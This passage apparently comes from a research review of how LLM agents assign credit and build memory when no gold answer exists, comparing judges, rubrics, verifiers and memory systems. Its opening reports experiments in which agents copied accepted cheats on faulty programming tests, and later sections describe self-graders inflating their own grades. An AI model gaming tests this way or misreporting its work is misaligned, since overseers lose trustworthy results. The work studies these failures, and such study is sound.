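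Labelling a cheat as bad only partly stops agents from copying it. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. A note saying that the test was known to be faulty cut copying from 86% to 44% with GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% with GPT-5.6 Luna. Deleting the cheat from the record might work better, but Vaid didn't test this.

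Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

The habit can carry over to other tasks, which matters for reuse. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The notes passed on little of the habit, which is mildly encouraging for memories that store short lessons instead of whole runs.

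The result may not apply to a memory that stores the code itself, because the agents copied code in the other experiments. All of the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. It is still unknown whether a cheat that enters a shared memory or a training set has a lasting effect.

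## What changes when no gold answer is available?

The lucky runs, leaked answers and faulty tests described so far all come from tasks where someone had written an answer or a test. Most real work has neither. A shop that asks an agent to refund March's duplicate orders has no list of the duplicates, because finding them is part of the job.

The usual substitute is a judge, often the same model as the agent. Finding the parts that worked may then be harder than it looks, for these reasons:

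1. To judge a step, the judge may have to solve the task itself.
2. A judge that resembles the agent tends to miss the same mistakes.
3. Mistakes that the judge accepts go into memory, where they influence later runs and the grading of those runs.

If all of this is true, a memory could fill up with errors while the judge keeps reporting success.

### Does judging a step require solving the task?

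A judge has to think of comparing delivery addresses, and then compare them for all 40 orders, to notice the sixth duplicate in version one of the refund run. This is the same work the agent got wrong. *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that for customer support or open-ended research, building a program to check success is often as hard as doing the task. A gold answer would expose the missing refund immediately, but the uneven results on Who&When showed that it doesn't always help a judge find the step responsible.

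Checking is sometimes much easier than solving. In version two, a judge with access to the shop's order tool could request the second page and see whether it is empty, without knowing which orders are duplicates. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) lists similar checks for other kinds of work: code should compile, a citation should support the claim it is attached to, and the units in a calculation should be consistent.

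Such checks are much better at detecting bad work than at confirming good work. A database query that crashes is wrong whatever the right answer is, but one that runs and returns plausible rows may still answer the wrong question. Version one would pass most of these checks, since the agent read every page, the refund calls worked and the total adds up.

### How many accepted runs are bad?

Suppose 30% of runs succeed, and a judge accepts 80% of the good runs and 30% of the bad ones. Out of 100 runs, it accepts 24 of the 30 good ones and 21 of the 70 bad ones. So 21 of the 45 runs added to memory, or 47%, are bad. The share is this high even though the judge rejects most bad runs, because there are more than twice as many bad runs as good ones to begin with.

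The share of bad entries in memory is much lower for subtasks if 90% of them are sound and the judge is just as accurate. Out of 100 subtasks, the judge accepts 72 of the 90 sound ones and 3 of the 10 unsound ones, so 3 of the 75 it accepts, or 4%, are bad. Most of the improvement comes from the higher starting point, since even without a judge, only 10% of the stored subtasks would be bad.

But a judge may be less accurate on subtasks, which often have no visible outcome of their own. If it accepts 90% of the unsound subtasks because their mistakes look right to a similar model, then 9 of the 81 accepted subtasks (11%) are unsound, which is slightly worse than storing everything.

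The judge's errors also need to be independent. Suppose a developer asks the judge three times and stores only the subtasks it accepts every time. If its errors are independent, it accepts 51% of the sound subtasks all three times (0.8³) and 2.7% of the unsound ones (0.3³), so 0.6% of the stored subtasks are unsound. If it makes the same errors each time, that share stays at 4%.

Errors can also cluster in one type of subtask. If the judge always accepts reading only one page as enough, every stored procedure for finding orders could be flawed even though 96% of the memory is sound.

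### An audit of agent memories

The 47% is close to what happens in practice. ReasoningBank is a memory system that writes lessons from every run and uses a judge to label them as coming from a success or a failure. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues ran it on WebArena and compared the judge's labels with the benchmark's own checks, which ReasoningBank never saw (*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, 2026). The table shows the share of "success" memories that came from failed runs.

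| WebArena tasks | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 52.9% | 59.5% |
| Reddit | 30.2% | 60.0% |
| Shop administration | 42.6% | 48.1% |

The published counts also give a rough estimate of the judge's accuracy. On the 187 shopping tasks, it accepted about 55% of GPT-5.4-mini's good runs and 29% of its bad ones. For Gemini, it accepted 55% of the good runs and 49% of the bad ones, so the judge's label was almost useless. About 53% of the Gemini runs it labelled as successes had failed, compared with 56% of all Gemini's shopping runs.

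The judge also labelled successful runs as failures. Of the Gemini shopping memories labelled as failures, 41% came from runs that had passed WebArena's checks, so the model was explaining failures that hadn't happened. Those checks also contain errors, as the lucky "N/A" answers showed, so the true percentages may be somewhat different.

Agent Workflow Memory had a similar problem. It stores workflows only from runs that its judge accepts, but about half of its shopping workflows came from failed runs, compared with 11% to 19% of its Reddit workflows.

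A third system, Agent Skill Induction, gave credit to the wrong part of a successful run. It writes code functions and tests each one by having the agent call it at the start of a run. If the function fails, the agent can still finish the task without it, and the judge then approves the run and the system stores the broken function. With GPT-5.4-mini on shopping tasks, the function failed immediately in 72% of the tests, and the judge still approved more than half of those runs. Checking whether the function returned an error would have caught these failures, but a gold answer for the task wouldn't have, because the agent did complete the task.

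Hajimiri and colleagues doubt that a stronger judge would solve the problem. The judges in these systems read only the agent's text and sometimes the final page. A stronger model given the same input still can't tell whether the agent found a price on an earlier page or made it up. Showing the judge every page from a ten-step run could take hundreds of thousands of tokens.

### Does the judge share the agent's blind spots?

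Asadolahi and colleagues had models answer factual questions and then grade their own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 accepted 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini accepted 54%. The scoring differed slightly between models, so these figures aren't a ranking.

They then tested whether another verifier could correct the grades. For each stored answer, let U be the truth (1 for right, 0 for wrong), r the model's own grade and V the verifier's score. The self-grade's bias is b = r − U, and the verifier's error is ν = V − U. A useful verifier has to meet two conditions:

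- V is strongly correlated with U, so the verifier usually recognises right answers.
- ν is nearly uncorrelated with b, so the verifier doesn't repeat the self-grade's mistakes.

They call this the error-independence assumption. To see why it matters, suppose a developer moves each stored score part of the way towards the verifier's score. Write the verifier's error as ν = βb + η, where βb repeats the original bias and η is unrelated to it. The largest share of the bias's variance that this correction can remove is

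(1 − β)² Var(b) / [(1 − β)² Var(b) + Var(η)]

If η varies as much as b, the correction removes half the variance when β = 0, a fifth when β = 0.5 and none when β = 1. Asadolahi and colleagues call error independence a necessary condition, but their own formula implies that a verifier can still help if it repeats some of the bias.

The table shows how well several verifiers judged 300 answers by Haiku 4.5. The last column shows how much the correlation between the stored scores and the truth changed from its starting value of 0.22.

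| Verifier | Correlation with truth | Correlation of its errors with the bias | Change after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 as an adversarial judge | 0.22 | 0.36 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | +0.10 |
| Average of the three GPT judges | 0.20 | 0.33 | +0.05 |
| Verifier that retrieves evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | +0.59 |

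The larger GPT judges were better at recognising right answers, but they shared more of Haiku's mistakes than the smallest judge did. Combining the judges didn't help much either. When all three agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. The verifier that looked up evidence achieved most of the 0.75 gain that perfect labels would have given.

This is good evidence for giving a judge something to check against. It is weaker evidence against strong judges in general, because the GPT judges had to grade factual answers from memory and couldn't check facts they didn't know. In many agent runs, including those from Mohammadi's refund desk, a judge can find the evidence in the log.

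### When accepted mistakes influence later runs

Asadolahi and colleagues use the term "Echo Gap" for a memory in which the most overrated mistakes are also the ones that agents reuse most. If n is the number of times agents reuse a memory, the definition has two parts:

- Wrong memories get inflated grades on average: E[b | U = 0] > 0.
- Among wrong memories, more inflated ones get more reuse: Cov(b, n | U = 0) > 0.

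An inflated grade can increase a wrong memory's influence in two ways. The first is through retrieval, if the system favors memories with high scores. Suppose 10 of 100 memories are wrong, and the chance of retrieving a memory is proportional to e^(score/0.5). If the grader correctly gives the wrong memories a score of 0 and the rest a score of 1, the wrong ones account for 1.5% of retrievals. If it gives all 100 a score of 1, the wrong ones account for 10%, which is nearly seven times as much and the same share as if the system ignored scores.

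The second channel is trust. Even if the system retrieves memories only by similarity, the agent may see the grade and rely more on a memory marked correct. If it follows 80% of the memories marked correct and 20% of those marked wrong, a false "correct" label makes it four times as likely to follow a bad memory.

They tested the trust channel on BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that an agent answers by writing SQL database queries. For each question, the agent received the four most similar past questions, along with the queries it had written for them and the grades those queries got. The grader accepted 90% of the correct queries but also 76% of the wrong ones.

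The correction method, LUCID, changes a memory's grade from correct to wrong if any of these checks fails:

- **Execution:** The query crashes, times out or returns different results when repeated.
- **Empty result:** The query returns nothing although the question expects an answer.
- **Unexplained value:** The query filters on a name or other text that isn't in the question, which suggests that the agent copied it from another memory.

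None of these checks needs the right answer. They miss many wrong queries, but 90% of the memories they flagged were wrong, compared with about 46% of all memories. Demoting flagged memories helps on average if the fraction of them that are wrong is above h / (g + h), where g is the gain from demoting a wrong memory and h is the loss from demoting a good one. If g and h are equal, the threshold is 50%.

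The table shows the share of questions answered correctly, with the questions in two different orders.

| Memory | First order | Second order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Self-graded | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Corrected by LUCID | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

The agents differed only in whether their memory was self-graded or corrected, so this is decent evidence that false grades do harm. The 95% interval for the gain was 0.2 to 3.6 points in the first order and 2.1 to 5.6 in the second. But self-graded memory did slightly better than no memory, so the false grades reduced the benefit of memory but did not eliminate it.

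The evidence that mistakes snowball is much weaker. Of the memories that the agent had graded as correct, 42% were wrong. Asadolahi and colleagues calculate that grading errors alone would give only 28%, and attribute the difference to bad memories causing new mistakes. Their calculation assumes that the agent would otherwise be wrong 32% of the time, which is its error rate when the retrieved memories were clean. Yet the agent with no memory at all was wrong 47.6% of the time. With that figure, the same formula gives

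0.476 × 0.76 / (0.476 × 0.76 + 0.524 × 0.90) ≈ 43%

That is almost exactly what they observed, so snowballing isn't needed to explain it. Questions with clean memories may have been easier. The link between bad memories and errors persisted within each of the benchmark's difficulty levels, but similar questions can be hard for the same reason even if their difficulty labels differ. Even their own model predicts that the share of bad memories levels off. They didn't separately measure whether bad memories make later grading more lenient.

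### Rubrics that change during training

A rubric replaces the question "Did this run succeed?" with several narrower ones. DRACO, the training method from Gandhi and colleagues, writes new rubrics throughout training and uses them to divide credit among steps:

1. The agent attempts a task six times. A judge, GPT-5.4, writes criteria from the instructions and adds more after reading each attempt. It then merges them into one rubric for the task.
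2. The judge marks each attempt as pass, fail or not applicable on every criterion, and cites the steps responsible.
3. A program drops the criteria that no attempt failed. The reward for an attempt is (passes − fails) / (passes + fails).
4. GRPO turns these rewards into an advantage for each run.
5. The program divides the run's advantage among its steps. A step's quality, Q, is the share of the criteria citing it that passed. A step that no criterion cites gets the average quality of the cited ones.

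In a run with a positive advantage, each step's share of the reinforcement is its Q divided by the sum of Q over all steps. In a run with a negative advantage, 1 − Q replaces Q, so steps with lower Q get a larger share of the penalty.

The table shows a real run from training. The run failed three of its five criteria, but the other attempts did worse on average, so its advantage was positive.

| Step | Criteria passed | Criteria failed | Quality | Share of reinforcement |
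|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 23% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 12% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 8% |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 12% |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 8% |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.61 | 14% |

Steps 1 and 2 get the most reinforcement because of a single broad criterion that cited six of the seven steps. It is fairly typical for a step's credit to depend on one criterion, since the median step in training had only one citation. Steps 4 and 6 still get some reinforcement even though most of the criteria that cite them failed. DRACO can reduce a faulty step's share to zero, but it can't penalise the step in a run with a positive advantage.

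In the refund task, a rubric could catch a flaw that a check against the gold answer would miss. Handling pages properly was one of four recurring concerns in DRACO's rubrics, so the judge might well fail an agent that reads only the first page, even if that page happens to be enough. The missed duplicate is harder to catch. If one of the six attempts compares delivery addresses, the judge can make that a criterion for all six, but otherwise it has to generate the criterion without an example.

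Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on AppWorld and also tested it on banking tasks from τ-bench, which it hadn't trained on. The table shows the success rates.

| Training | AppWorld, standard | AppWorld, challenge | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4% | 49.7% | 15.8% |
| AppWorld's own tests, pass or fail | 80.0% | 59.9% | 17.6% |
| Fixed rubric, equal credit | 81.1% | 60.5% | 19.4% |
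| Changing rubrics, equal credit | 82.1% | 59.3% | 19.7% |
| DRACO | 85.3% | 61.5% | 20.4% |
| DRACO with the agent's model as judge | 81.1% | 61.0% | 21.1% |

DRACO did better than training on the true outcome, which is strong evidence that credit can be assigned usefully without a gold answer. But the comparison isn't quite even, because GPT-5.4 gave detailed feedback on many criteria while AppWorld's tests gave one bit per run. ProCredit showed that the same kind of tests can provide a better training signal when a developer uses the individual checks. Training on random rewards also reached 74.0% on the standard tasks, so some of the gain over the untrained model may have little to do with the quality of the feedback.

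The version that judged itself is more relevant here because it had neither a gold answer nor a stronger model. It did about as well as training on AppWorld's tests. To limit leniency, it counted a criterion as passed only if three separate judgments all passed it. This works best when the errors differ between judgments.

Qwen was too lenient as a judge. In a replay that used single judgments without extended reasoning, it passed 30% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had failed, but failed only 1.3% of those that GPT-5.4 had passed. Measured against GPT-5.4's judgments, Qwen's false-pass rate rose from 22% in the first quarter of training to 35% in the last.

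Dividing the credit among steps added 3.2 points on the standard tasks with changing rubrics, but only 0.8 with the fixed rubric. The agent soon passed nearly every fixed criterion, which left little to divide. Even with changing rubrics, the division had no effect on 48% of runs because all the criteria that counted had the same result.

Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that better task success doesn't prove that DRACO credits the right steps. They compared DRACO with equal credit but not with randomly shuffled citations, the control that nearly eliminated VICT's gain. DRACO also depends on the judge's criteria describing the task correctly, and no human raters checked those criteria.

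### Evaluators designed by the agent

An agent can design a set of judges once and keep it, instead of writing new criteria for every group of runs. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a system called SelfSuite. The agent's model reads the policy, the tool descriptions and three example tasks without answers, then writes one to three judges. A judge might check the final state, check compliance with the policy or look for unwanted side effects.

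After each attempt, a program reads the relevant records from the environment so the judges can see what changed. If they reject the attempt, the agent gets feedback and tries once more. The second attempt replaces the first only if the judges accept it or score it clearly higher.

Over five repeats of 50 tasks from τ²-bench and AppWorld, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 82.4% of tasks with SelfSuite and 76.4% without it. The 95% interval for the difference was −0.3 to 12.3 points. In a separate set of repeats, the gain was 7.8 points, with an interval of 0.6 to 15.1.

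The gain came mainly from the second attempt. Removing it lowered success by 7.8 points, with a drop in all five repeats. Removing the memory lowered success by 6.4 points on average, but the effect varied so much that it's unclear whether the memory helped. The experiment therefore supports using self-designed judges to decide when to retry, but is much weaker evidence for using them to decide what to store.

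Judges that the same model writes from the same materials can also differ widely. In one set of runs, the agent succeeded on 66% of airline tasks and about 90% of AppWorld tasks, but newly written judges accepted only 6% and 17%. In another set, the judges accepted 67% and 85%. The second set had been checked against expert labels, but that check didn't change the airline or AppWorld judges, so most of the difference probably comes from chance variation in how the model wrote them.

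The table shows how accurate the second set was. The last column applies the earlier base-rate arithmetic to these figures. It is only a rough estimate, because the error rates are per attempt and the success rates are per task.

| Tasks | Success rate | Bad attempts accepted | Good attempts rejected | Accepted work that is bad (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 39% | 26% | 23% |
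| Retail | 84.2% | 53% | 25% | 12% |
| Telecom | 79.6% | 13% | 23% | 4% |
| AppWorld | 90.8% | 29% | 23% | 4% |

The AppWorld judges accept about the same share of bad attempts as the judge in the 47% example, but far fewer of the AppWorld attempts are bad. On retail tasks, the judges accept more than half of the bad attempts, and the share of accepted attempts that are bad is only slightly below the 16% that would be bad without any filter.

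SelfSuite still assumes that a model can recognise its own mistakes once it sees the resulting records. This assumption failed for Claude Opus 4.8 on telecom tasks, where the judges scored failed attempts slightly higher than successful ones. Always choosing the better of the two attempts would have raised success by 18 points.

### What ten expert labels can add

A company that introduces an agent can usually have an expert grade a few of the agent's first tasks. Asgari and colleagues simulated this with ten pass-or-fail labels for each of five groups of tasks, and used the labels in two ways.

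One approach was to adjust SelfSuite's judges using ten labels. It used six to propose a change, such as dropping a judge or moving the pass threshold, and the other four to decide whether to accept it. Success rose from 82.4% to 84.4%, a gain of 2.0 points (95% interval 0.2 to 3.8). But the labels changed the judges only for retail, and most of the gain came from AppWorld. The adjusted version kept the same judges in every repeat, while the original wrote new ones each time, so the gain may come more from a lucky set of judges than from the labels.

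Four labels are also a weak test of a judge, because one that is right 70% of the time will agree with all four 24% of the time (0.7⁴). If a judge accepts 30% of failed runs, a developer needs about 80 failed runs to measure that rate to within 10 percentage points. If a fifth of runs fail, the developer has to label about 400 runs to find that many.

The other use of the ten labelled tasks was to write the first lessons for Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), a memory system that maintains a playbook of advice. Starting with these lessons raised ACE's success from 81.2% to 84.0%, but the interval for the gain was −4.6 to 10.2 points.

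More labels didn't obviously help either. When Asgari and colleagues gave their own version of ACE the true result of every run, it succeeded in 80.4% of tasks, compared with 83.6% when it graded itself. The difference is within the noise, but it suggests that accurate verdicts on whole runs may not be enough. The study only used labels for whole runs, whereas an expert who marked each of the four subtasks in ten refund runs would provide 40 labels for the parts.

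## Which subtasks should be stored, and do later runs improve?

Developers rarely know for certain whether a subtask was sound, so storing one is a bet. It pays off on average if

p × gain > (1 − p) × harm

where p is the probability that the subtask was sound, the gain is how much a sound one helps a later run, and the harm is how much an unsound one hurts it. In other words, p must be above harm / (gain + harm).

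Suppose that reusing a sound subtask raises a later run's chance of success by 5 percentage points, and reusing an unsound one lowers it by 15. Reuse then helps on average only if the subtask's chance of being sound is above 15 / (5 + 15) = 75%. Reusing a subtask with a 90% chance of being sound raises the later run's chance of success by an average of 3 points (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 15), while reusing one with a 70% chance lowers it by an average of 1 point.

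The harm can easily exceed the gain when the agent is already good at the job. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time without memory can gain at most 10 percentage points from a stored procedure but could lose up to 90. Reading the memory also takes tokens. If the agent could gain 1 point by spending those tokens on extra steps, the threshold in the example rises to 80%.

"Sound" has to include working in later runs, so the one-page procedure from version two of the refund run doesn't count.

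### What four rules keep from the refund run

Developers usually apply a simple rule instead of estimating p. The table shows what four such rules do with the subtasks for finding orders and identifying duplicates. An ideal rule would keep the page loop and the matching by address, and discard the other two.

| Rule | Page loop (version one, failed) | Matching by account (version one, failed) | Reading one page (version two, passed) | Matching by address (version two, passed) |
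|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only successful runs | Discard | Discard | Keep | Keep |
| Salvage good parts of any run | Keep | Keep if the model misses the flaw | Keep if the model misses the flaw | Keep |
| Keep a subtask if its result agrees with the run's | Discard | Keep as a warning if the monitor detects the flaw | Keep if the monitor misses the flaw | Keep |
| Test each lesson first | Keep if it changes the agent's behaviour | Keep if the model misses the flaw | Keep if the model misses the flaw | Keep if it changes the agent's behaviour |

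Keeping only successful runs requires no judgment about their parts, but it makes the wrong choice about page handling. Successful runs can also be wasteful. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that empties a shopping cart one item at a time, although a single command would do it. The paper's system writes a tip recommending that command, and it also writes tips from clean successes and from errors that the agent recovered from. On held-out AppWorld tasks, the tips raised the share of scenarios completed by up to 14.3 percentage points.

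The system in the *Lemon Agent Technical Report* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) saves code, tool choices and key decisions from both successful and failed runs. For example, a data analysis might reach the wrong conclusion but contain useful intermediate steps. The system ignores retrieved memories that aren't similar enough to the new task, and doesn't store a new memory if it already has several like it. Both filters measure similarity, so they can't distinguish the page loop from the one-page procedure. Lemon Agent scored 91.36% on GAIA, but it also has enhanced search and image tools, so this score doesn't isolate the effect of its memory.

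*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) tests salvaging more directly. After each run, GPT-5.5 writes lessons from what went well and badly, without seeing the correct answer. The agent answered correctly 68.1% of the time without memory, 71.0% with lessons from local failures, 72.2% with lessons from local successes and 73.2% with both. All three kinds of memory improved accuracy, but the differences between them were within the noise. The main experiment didn't include a memory built only from passing runs, so it doesn't show whether salvaging beats the stricter rule.

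### When the parts and the run disagree

*FRAMES* (Periasami, Luo and colleagues, 2026) stores subtasks from a humanoid robot that carries boxes. A monitor, a model that takes camera images and contact data as input, classifies each subtask as a success or failure. The robot later retrieves a subtask only if this result matches the result of the whole task, so it can reuse successes from successful tasks and learn from failures in failed ones. The rule excludes successful subtasks from failed tasks because those successes may have been temporary or wrong. For example, a robot might appear to have a firm grip on a box and then drop it while turning.

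Whether this exclusion makes sense depends on how errors spread and how good the monitor is. The table uses the earlier ten-subtask example to show what share of the accepted subtasks in failed runs would be sound.

| Check on each subtask | Independent faults | First fault spoils the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 36% |
| Accurate monitor (accepts 92% of sound subtasks and 5% of unsound ones) | 99% | 91% |
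| Weak monitor (accepts 80% of sound subtasks and 90% of unsound ones) | 83% | 33% |

With a 75% threshold, local successes in failed runs are worth storing in both cases with the accurate monitor. With the weak monitor, they are worth storing only if faults are independent.

The robot's monitor seems to be the accurate one. In 100 simulated trials, it accepted 46 of 50 successes and none of the 50 failures, although it labelled two of the failures as still in progress. If it does as well in longer tasks, the agreement rule discards many good subtasks. Periasami and colleagues have so far evaluated only the monitor, not the memory.

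### Testing a lesson before storing it

A developer can also test a lesson at the decision it came from. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, do this with a method called Anchor:

1. After a run, the model picks up to five important steps. It writes a hint for each one and rates the action taken there from −1 (bad) to 1 (good).
2. A program restores the text that the agent saw before that step. It measures how likely the agent is to choose each available action with and without the hint, but doesn't carry out any action.
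3. It discards the hint if the probabilities barely change.
4. It keeps a hint from a good action only if the hint makes that action more likely and the agent's top choice. It keeps a hint from a bad action if the hint makes that action less likely or puts another action on top.

The program measures the change in step 3 in bits, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A hint must score at least 0.05 if it comes from a good action and 0.12 if it comes from a bad one. Suppose the agent can either request a second page of orders or stop. A hint that raises the chance of requesting the page from 40% to 90% scores 0.21 and passes. One that raises it from 90% to 95% scores only 0.007. Anchor discards this second hint, though it is sound, because the agent hardly needs it.

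The table shows results with Qwen3.5-27B on 402 ALFWorld tasks, after building the memory from 200 others.

| Hints stored | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 61.2% |
| All | 73.4% |
| Those that change the probabilities enough | 74.9% |
| Those that also change them in the right direction | 96.3% |

Using the full test gained about 23 points over storing everything, with 41% fewer memories. Nearly all of that gain came from checking the direction of the change.

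However, the "right direction" depends on the model's own rating in step 1. If the model wrongly rates matching by account as a good action, a hint recommending it can still pass Anchor's test by making the agent more likely to do it. The ratings were probably decent on ALFWorld, where many mistakes are obvious afterwards, but they may be much worse for a mistake like the missed duplicate.

The probability test is also coarse on ALFWorld because it uses only the first token of each action. It can distinguish "take" from "open", but not taking a knife from taking a spoon. The test requires a list of available actions and access to the model's token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

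### Keeping the verifier's score

Most admission rules use a score once and then forget it. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MemGuard*, keep the score with the memory and use it again at retrieval. A model first reads the finished run and scores it from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

- whether the agent completed the task
- whether the evidence in the log supports the result
- whether the agent's actions were valid
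- whether the lesson would transfer to other tasks

A program rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 and averages them to get a reward. It also calculates a confidence value from how well the labels, scores and explanations agree. A memory becomes active only if its reward is at least 0.70 (an average score of 3.8 out of 5) and its confidence is at least 0.60.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent filters a table and edits the first row without checking that it is the right one. The scores are 3, 3, 3 and 2, which gives a reward of about 0.44. MemGuard stores a provisional warning to check the row's identity before editing, but doesn't store the procedure. Lessons from failures can reach later agents only as warnings like this, at most two per task.

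The reward and confidence later affect how high a memory ranks in search results and which memory takes precedence when two conflict. To test whether this helps, Wang and colleagues included a control that uses the verifier to admit memories but ignores its score afterwards. The table shows success on WebArena.

| Model | No memory | ReasoningBank | Verifier-only control | MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
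| Qwen-3.5-Flash | 32.8% | 38.6% | 42.6% | 44.2% |
| Qwen-3.5-Plus | 44.2% | 50.5% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.4% | 45.4% | 49.6% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.4% | 63.1% | 67.8% | 69.1% |

Across all four models and four benchmarks, MemGuard beat ReasoningBank by an average of 4.2 points and the control by 2.5. MemGuard also merges duplicates and archives old memories, so its lead over the control doesn't come only from keeping the score.

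The verifier seems fairly accurate on whole runs. When Wang and colleagues compared its decisions with the benchmarks' results, they found it had accepted 9.3% of the failed runs. ReasoningBank's judge did far worse in Hajimiri and colleagues' audit, perhaps partly because it was given much less of the log.

But the score describes the whole run, and MemGuard copies it to every memory drawn from that run. In version one of the refund run, the page loop and the matching by account would start with the same score. If the verifier detects the missing refund, the page loop is unlikely to become active. If it doesn't, the flawed matching scores as well as the page loop. GRPO's equal credit has the same problem, but MemGuard's score also influences every later retrieval.

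Lessons from failed runs can also attribute the failure to the wrong step. Two annotators examined 200 risky-looking lessons from failed runs. In 44, the main problem was a wrong explanation of the failure. MemGuard rejected, merged, archived or held back 36 of these, but left the other 8 active as warnings.

On 2,294 software issues in chronological order, MemGuard's lead over ReasoningBank grew from zero in the first fifth to 5.9 points in the last. The test included no agent without memory for comparison, so it can't rule out that the lead grew partly because ReasoningBank got worse as its memory filled up.

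### A plain agent with the same budget

An agent without memory can use the same tokens to take more steps. Hajimiri and colleagues compared such an agent with ReasoningBank, Agent Workflow Memory and Agent Skill Induction on 655 WebArena tasks. The memory and skill methods had up to 10 steps per task, and the plain agent had up to 15. A program also removed duplicated text from the pages the plain agent read, which mainly saved tokens. The table shows the results with Gemini 3 Flash.

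| Agent | Success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, 15 steps | 44.8% | 73,600 |
| Agent Skill Induction | 41.0% | 107,300 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 39.3% | 99,300 |
| ReasoningBank | 39.3% | 82,600 |

The plain agent also had the highest average success with the other two models, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen 3.6-27B. On a benchmark of office software, it tied with ReasoningBank at 55.6%.

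This seems to contradict the gains that Wang and colleagues reported for ReasoningBank. Both studies used Gemini 3 Flash on the same four WebArena sites, so the next table shows the averages recalculated for just those sites.

| Agent | Hajimiri and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 41.4% (10 steps) | 40.7% (30 steps) |
| No memory, more steps | 44.8% (15 steps) | – |
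| ReasoningBank | 39.3% (10 steps) | 46.8% (30 steps) |
| MemGuard | – | 52.1% (30 steps) |

The agents without memory did about equally well in both studies, so the difference between the studies comes mostly from ReasoningBank. It was 2 points worse than no memory in one study and 6 points better in the other. A difference this large is unlikely to be noise.

The step limit may explain part of this result. Hajimiri and colleagues found that memories could lead the agent to do extra navigation and unnecessary checks, which do more harm when it has only 10 steps. But they also ran Qwen 3.6-27B on three of the sites with 15 steps for the memory methods and 20 for the plain agent, and the ranking stayed mostly the same.

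The implementations of ReasoningBank also differed. Hajimiri and colleagues ran the released code, while Wang and colleagues gave ReasoningBank the same agent interface and retrieval settings as MemGuard. This may have affected the quality of the stored lessons, since the audit had found many mislabelled lessons in the released version.

The studies also count tokens differently. Hajimiri and colleagues measured 17,000 to 27,000 tokens per task for ReasoningBank's judging, writing and retrieval. Wang and colleagues list no extra tokens for ReasoningBank. For MemGuard with Gemini 3 Flash, they report 72,800 tokens per task in total over the four benchmarks, compared with 71,500 without memory. If that count is complete, an agent without memory could take almost no extra steps if given the same number of tokens as MemGuard, and MemGuard would probably keep its lead. Neither study tested this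 directly.

More steps also eventually stop helping. On the Reddit tasks, the plain agent's success levelled off at around 25 steps, so an agent with a larger budget may do better to use the remainder for memory. Memory may also be more useful for repetitive work than for WebArena's largely self-contained tasks. Hajimiri and colleagues tested only methods that learn during the evaluation, whereas a company can build a memory once and reuse it in thousands of later runs, so that building it adds little computation per run.

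### Counting successes after reuse

A developer who isn't sure whether a lesson is sound can store it and see how later runs go. In SelfSuite, Asgari and colleagues count how often each lesson "helps" and "hurts". Each time the agent retrieves a lesson, the lesson gets a "help" if the attempt succeeds and a "hurt" if it fails. Lessons that keep preceding failures lose influence, and the system can eventually delete them.

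This repeats the original credit problem. The agent retrieves up to five lessons for a task, and all of them get the same mark, even if only one of them affected the result. The marks also depend on how hard the tasks are, as in this invented example:

| Lesson | Success without it | Success with it | Marks after 100 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful lesson for easy tasks | 90% | 75% | 75 helps, 25 hurts |
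| Useful lesson for hard tasks | 20% | 40% | 40 helps, 60 hurts |

A developer who trusted these counts would keep the harmful lesson and delete the useful one. Withholding each lesson at random in half of the runs would allow a fair comparison, but many lessons will never be used in enough runs for this to work. For the harmful lesson, the 95% margin of error shrinks to the size of the 15-point effect only after about 50 runs with the lesson and 50 without.

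### When sound skills expire

A subtask can pass every test when a developer stores it and still become wrong later. Suppose the shop's refund tool switches, without notice, from reading amounts in dollars to reading them in cents. A stored call that refunds "30" used to give the customer $30 but now gives them 30 cents, and the tool still reports success.

*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on changes like this. The agents completed a task with a calendar, task list or email tool, then did a similar task after the researchers changed one detail of the tool. In one case, the calendar field "attendees" became "guests". The tool accepted calls with the old name but saved the event without any participants. The table shows success on the later task.

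| Documentation | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't explain what the values mean | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |

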